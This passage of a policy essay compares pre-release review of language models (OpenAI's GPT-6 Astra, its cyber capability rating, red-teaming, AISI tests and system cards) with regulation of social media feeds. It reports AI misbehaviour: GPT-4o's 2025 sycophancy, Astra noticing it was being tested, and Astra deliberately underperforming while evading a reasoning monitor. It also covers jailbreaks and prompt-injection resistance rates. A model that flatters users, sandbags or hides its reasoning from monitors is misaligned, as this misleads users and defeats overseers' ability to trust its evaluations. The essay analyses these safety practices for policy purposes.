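Drug trials also rely on the fact that one patient's pill rarely affects patients in the control group, a condition that feeds often break. A trial of Facebook's 2018 change, like the company's A/B tests, would have missed the political parties that turned negative in response. To catch such reactions, approval would have to be temporary, with a second review after about a year.

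Requiring approval before release could protect the largest companies from competition. A new service does not have the millions of users needed to test for rare harms. Exempting small services would help, but a growing company would then face the full requirements just as it began to challenge the leaders. Approval also favours whatever ranking is already running. If every change needed permission, Facebook's fix for reshares would have waited in the same queue as changes meant to raise engagement. Safety changes therefore need a fast route, with a check afterwards that they were safety changes.

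The objection about state power is the most serious. An official who can refuse a ranking because it spreads harmful posts has to decide which posts are harmful. A government could use that power against a feed that gives its critics a large audience. It might not even need to refuse approval, since companies waiting for it have good reason to please the government. American courts are especially hostile to rules that require the government's permission before speech. The EU has fewer constitutional obstacles, but the Commission is a political body, not an independent regulator.

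A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. A company could test a major ranking change on up to 5% of its users without approval. Before expanding the change to more users, it would send the regulator its results on a fixed list of measures, such as night-time use by minors and views of content that users say they do not want. The launch could continue if the results stayed within published limits or the regulator did not object within two weeks. Facebook gave its team a little over a month to set the 2018 weights, so two more weeks would not have been a great burden. The rule would still miss rare harms and slow changes in what people post, and someone would have to choose the measures. But the regulator would judge every platform by limits set in advance, which would leave it less room to punish a feed for its politics.

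## How language models are reviewed before release, compared with feeds

A rule requiring platforms to send test results to a regulator before a full launch would be new for feeds. The largest AI companies already do something similar with language models, partly by choice. They test a model before the public can use it, compare the results with limits set in advance, let some outsiders examine it, and publish a long report at release. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a well-documented example.

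### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI defines its thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

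- find unknown flaws in many hardened (specially protected) real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet new security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later.

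OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from training, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In another trial, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser to attack but no advice, and it produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the browser's protections, and Astra took 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official version.

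Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved a challenge in the hardest group. OpenAI still chose the stricter rating. The threshold leaves room for judgment because it doesn't define "many" systems. TikTok had similar freedom when it rated its rabbit-hole risk "Medium", but OpenAI published much more of its evidence, so outsiders can dispute OpenAI's rating.

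OpenAI put the main safeguards in place before releasing Astra. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In tests with such prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI systems monitor for misuse by users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself, and they can block a response or stop a task. An internal advisory group recommended the release, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The Critical rating raised the standard of protection, but nobody outside the company had to approve the release.

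The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own evidence three months later. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
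|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating. They mostly concern the second condition, an attack on a hardened target from start to finish. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore measured the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra just before its November release but published the results about two weeks after the release.

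The nearest counterpart for feeds to a language model's capability threshold is a guardrail metric. Both set a limit in advance, but a guardrail metric measures what happened to users during a test rather than what a model could do if misused. Feed companies have also used guardrail metrics to protect engagement, as Facebook did with its reshare fix and TikTok did with its screen-time tools.

### Red-teaming and slow harms

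Red-teaming means trying to make a system behave harmfully to find its faults before others do. OpenAI used automated attackers, its own staff and four outside firms to red-team Astra. Much of the internal work relied on the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' detailed rules, which ordinary users can't see. The automated searches found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. The outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

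A small failure rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, it resists all n attempts with probability rⁿ. OpenAI reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chance of resisting them all would rise from about 2% to 81%. Over 1,000 attempts, the better model would have only a 12% chance of resisting them all. Attackers learn from their failures, so real attempts aren't independent and these figures are only a rough guide.

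Automated accounts test feeds in much the same way that red-teamers test language models. Both methods use artificial behaviour to provoke a bad result, and neither can show how often real users get one. But a red-teamer can usually recognise a failure in a single answer, such as working instructions for an attack, while a harmful feed may contain no item that is clearly a failure on its own. In Chase Nasca's TikTok feed, for example, a tester looking only for forbidden videos would have missed most of the troubling ones. To red-team a feed properly, a company would have to simulate weeks of viewing and judge the whole sequence.

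Language models can also cause harm gradually, and OpenAI has begun to test for some of this harm. It tests models on conversations in which no single message reveals that a user may be planning self-harm or violence. For users under 18, it also measures whether the model encourages emotional reliance. These tests go beyond single prompts, but a simulated conversation is still much shorter than months of daily use.

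A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra, and the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to deliberately answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, but had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A capability test is unreliable if the model can secretly underperform. An A/B test of a feed avoids this problem because the ranking model is operating normally for real users.

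### Outside testers and limited access

AISI was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years. Before Astra's release, it examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning and found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring harder. But AISI had limited time and could not finish testing Astra on longer tasks that involve using tools. FTI had a similar problem when it audited X's feeds, because X's experts were not always available.

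Even so, these testers could examine the model before its public release, while outsiders usually start testing a feed only after launch. But OpenAI controls the testers' access, so they are independent "by permission", as Michael Wagner said of the academics who worked with Meta in 2020. AISI can still publish results that a company might prefer to keep private.

OpenAI also limits who can use Astra's most sensitive abilities. It first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, then planned to extend that access through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak had two tiers in August, Blue and Red, with different models and restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a sample attack that proves a flaw is real, while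 the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

Platforms also release feed changes to a small group first, but they normally choose those users at random so that they can compare them with everyone else. OpenAI chooses people it trusts, which reduces the risk of misuse but reveals little about how untrustworthy users would behave. Vetting users would do little to make a feed safer, because the person at risk is often the viewer.

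### Which steps the law requires

Many of these practices began as voluntary commitments, but some now have a legal basis. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by red-teaming, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publicly summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement of outside evaluators. Each company still sets its own risk thresholds and does not have to use outside evaluators. No UK law requires developers to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to their models.

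| Practice for language models | Legal status | Nearest counterpart for feeds | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Required by the EU for models with systemic risk | Automated accounts | Voluntary, mostly by outsiders |
| Capability thresholds | Company sets them; California requires a published framework | Guardrail metrics | Voluntary |
| Outside testing before release | Voluntary | No established practice | None |
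| Limited access | Voluntary | Staged release | Voluntary |
| System card | California requires some of the contents | Public explanation of ranking | Required by the DSA |
| A/B tests | Voluntary | A/B tests and holdout groups | Voluntary; Ofcom recommends logging some harms |
| Outside audit every year | Required for ChatGPT once its DSA duties apply | DSA audit | Required for the largest platforms |

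The EU and the UK also require some risk assessments before a company changes its feed, but the company does them itself. For both language models and feeds, the law mostly covers what a company must examine and disclose, and rarely sets a test result that would stop a launch.

### Two kinds of system card

A model card is a published document that describes a model's intended use, tests and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to report results for different groups of people as well as the overall average. They gave short example cards for a smile detector and for a model that scores comments for toxicity.

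OpenAI now publishes much longer "system cards". Meta uses the same name for something different. In June 2023 it released 22 system cards explaining how AI ranks content in different parts of Facebook and Instagram. A comparison between the Astra card and Meta's original card for the Facebook Feed shows how little the two have in common:

| Field | OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra | Meta's card for Facebook Feed |
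|---|---|---|
| How the system works | Short, general account of training | Steps from gathering posts to ranking them |
| Data | Broad description of training data | Types of signals, such as a user's past interactions |
| Test results | Many, often compared with an earlier model | None |
| Results for particular groups | Separate tests for users under 18 | None |
| Known faults | Several, including the model's ability to hide some of its reasoning | No measured faults |
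| Outside testing | Names several testers and describes some limits of their work | None |
| User controls | Mostly special access and alerts for businesses | Ways to hide posts, choose favourites and change the feed |

Readers learn more about why a post appeared from Meta's card, and more about how the system can fail from OpenAI's. Meta's card doesn't give the weights in the scoring formula, so readers can't work out how much a comment counts compared with a like. It is mainly a guide for users and is not evidence that anyone checked the feed for harm.

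The Astra card is also OpenAI's own account, and it leaves out details that might help attackers. But it includes a dated list of corrections. For example, OpenAI revised some health results on 22 September because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. Readers of the 2020 election study had no such list for Facebook's feed.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, whereas the DSA's threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly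 users in the EU.

ChatGPT's audience size was easier to establish than its legal category. By February 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly EU users. The Commission still had to decide whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine, since a traditional one returns links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that February that services should be classified by what they do for users, and that ChatGPT therefore qualified. The designation came about ten months after OpenAI's disclosure.

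OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to bring ChatGPT into compliance with the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). It will then have the same duties as the largest platforms on systemic risks, yearly audits and researchers' access to data. Rijo also lists an independent compliance department, transparency reports every six months and a public archive of any advertisements on the service. If ChatGPT recommends content to users, OpenAI must offer an option that does not rely on profiling.

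The duty to assess critical new functions before launch will apply too. Some tests in the Astra card, such as those on eating disorders and emotional reliance among under-18s, would be useful for that assessment. But OpenAI chose difficult examples and warns that the scores don't show how often problems occur in normal use. A DSA assessment also needs to consider how many people a problem might affect.

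Thresholds based on capability and thresholds based on number of users each miss cases that the other would include. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level before the public had used it, so a count of users would not have indicated the danger. A modest change to a popular service, such as the one OpenAI made in April 2025, can cause widespread harm without giving the system any dangerous new ability.

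### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

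Part of the cause resembled Facebook's 2018 change. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could reward flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI checked the update before release. Its standard tests mostly looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. According to the newsletter Interconnects, these tests measured engagement time and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly on user approval and then judged the result by user approval, a mistake similar to the one Facebook had made with its 2018 metric.

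Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* explains that they were told to look at tone and style, but not specifically at sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the test results were favourable. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake, since the company trusted the numbers over people who had noticed something wrong.

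Willison was right about this launch, but a rule that any tester's doubt must stop a release would be hard to follow. Hunches are sometimes wrong, and companies rarely publish the false alarms. It would have been better to test the doubt by measuring the model's behavior. For example, OpenAI could have asked both versions the same factual questions, with the user stating a wrong answer in half of them, and counted how often each version agreed with the wrong answer.

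OpenAI realised by Sunday 27 April that the update had gone wrong, and began restoring the previous version the next day. Facebook took almost three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. OpenAI probably acted faster partly because users could see the flattery in a single reply and post it online, whereas nobody can tell from one angry post that a feed has changed for everyone.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early. These changes address the decision that failed, but OpenAI still applies the rules itself.

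### Are feeds ahead on experiments and audits?

Randomised tests, including companies' routine A/B tests and the experiments on political attitudes, have provided stronger evidence about feeds than about language models. The evidence in the Astra card comes mainly from prepared tests, simulations and red-teaming, none of which can show how months of use affect someone.

Some evidence of this kind exists for language models too. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation, then measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Feed companies run more tests, but this helps safety only to a limited extent because most of the tests measure engagement.

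The largest feeds have had compulsory yearly audits under the DSA since 2024, while the AI Act and California's law do not require them for language models. In practice, the audits of feeds have often failed to test what the feeds recommend. Feeds are not the only systems that face yearly audits by law. The DSA's audits also cover shops and search engines, and will soon cover ChatGPT. Outside the DSA, New York City employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

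### What each field could borrow

Feed companies could publish a card with test results for each major ranking change. Cards for every small adjustment would be too many to read. Each card would state what the company expected to improve, which harms it measured and how the results differed for heavy users and minors. The results could soon go out of date, as one of Instagram's did, but the card would still be useful because outsiders could repeat the measurements and see what had changed.

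They could also red-team a private copy of a new feed with automated accounts that imitate vulnerable users for several simulated weeks. This could catch a feed that quickly fills with dieting videos before any teenager sees it. It would miss problems that depend on real people's reactions, such as the extra late-night viewing after the celebrity bedtime clips, so a live test would still have to follow.

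Thresholds set in advance would be harder to apply to feeds. Most people agree that a tool for breaking into hardened networks is dangerous, but they disagree about how many angry posts or videos about depression are too many. A company might also choose a limit that it knows its feed will meet. For measures that people agree on more, such as minors' use after midnight, a public limit would at least prevent the company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results.

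In the other direction, AI companies could use long holdout groups to study effects such as flattery and emotional dependence. But users kept on an older model would miss its successor's safety improvements. Someone left on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have a model much easier to jailbreak than Astra. Companies could avoid this by giving everyone the new safeguards and varying only features such as memory or personality. Even a long test would be useless for the most extreme risks, such as a major cyberattack, because companies should not wait for the harm to happen before acting.

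Yearly audits are too infrequent for individual models. OpenAI, for example, replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months. An auditor could instead check whether a company followed its own framework at each launch, and repeat a sample of the company's tests on the current model. For GPT-4o, an auditor could have asked who overruled the testers and why.

Giving researchers access to data would also be valuable, but conversations with a chatbot can be more private than a list of videos someone has watched. People discuss illnesses, relationships and crimes with chatbots, and removing their names may not hide who they are. OpenAI could let vetted researchers run approved analyses on its servers and take away only totals for large groups. Without reading any messages, they could measure, for example, what share of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours a day.
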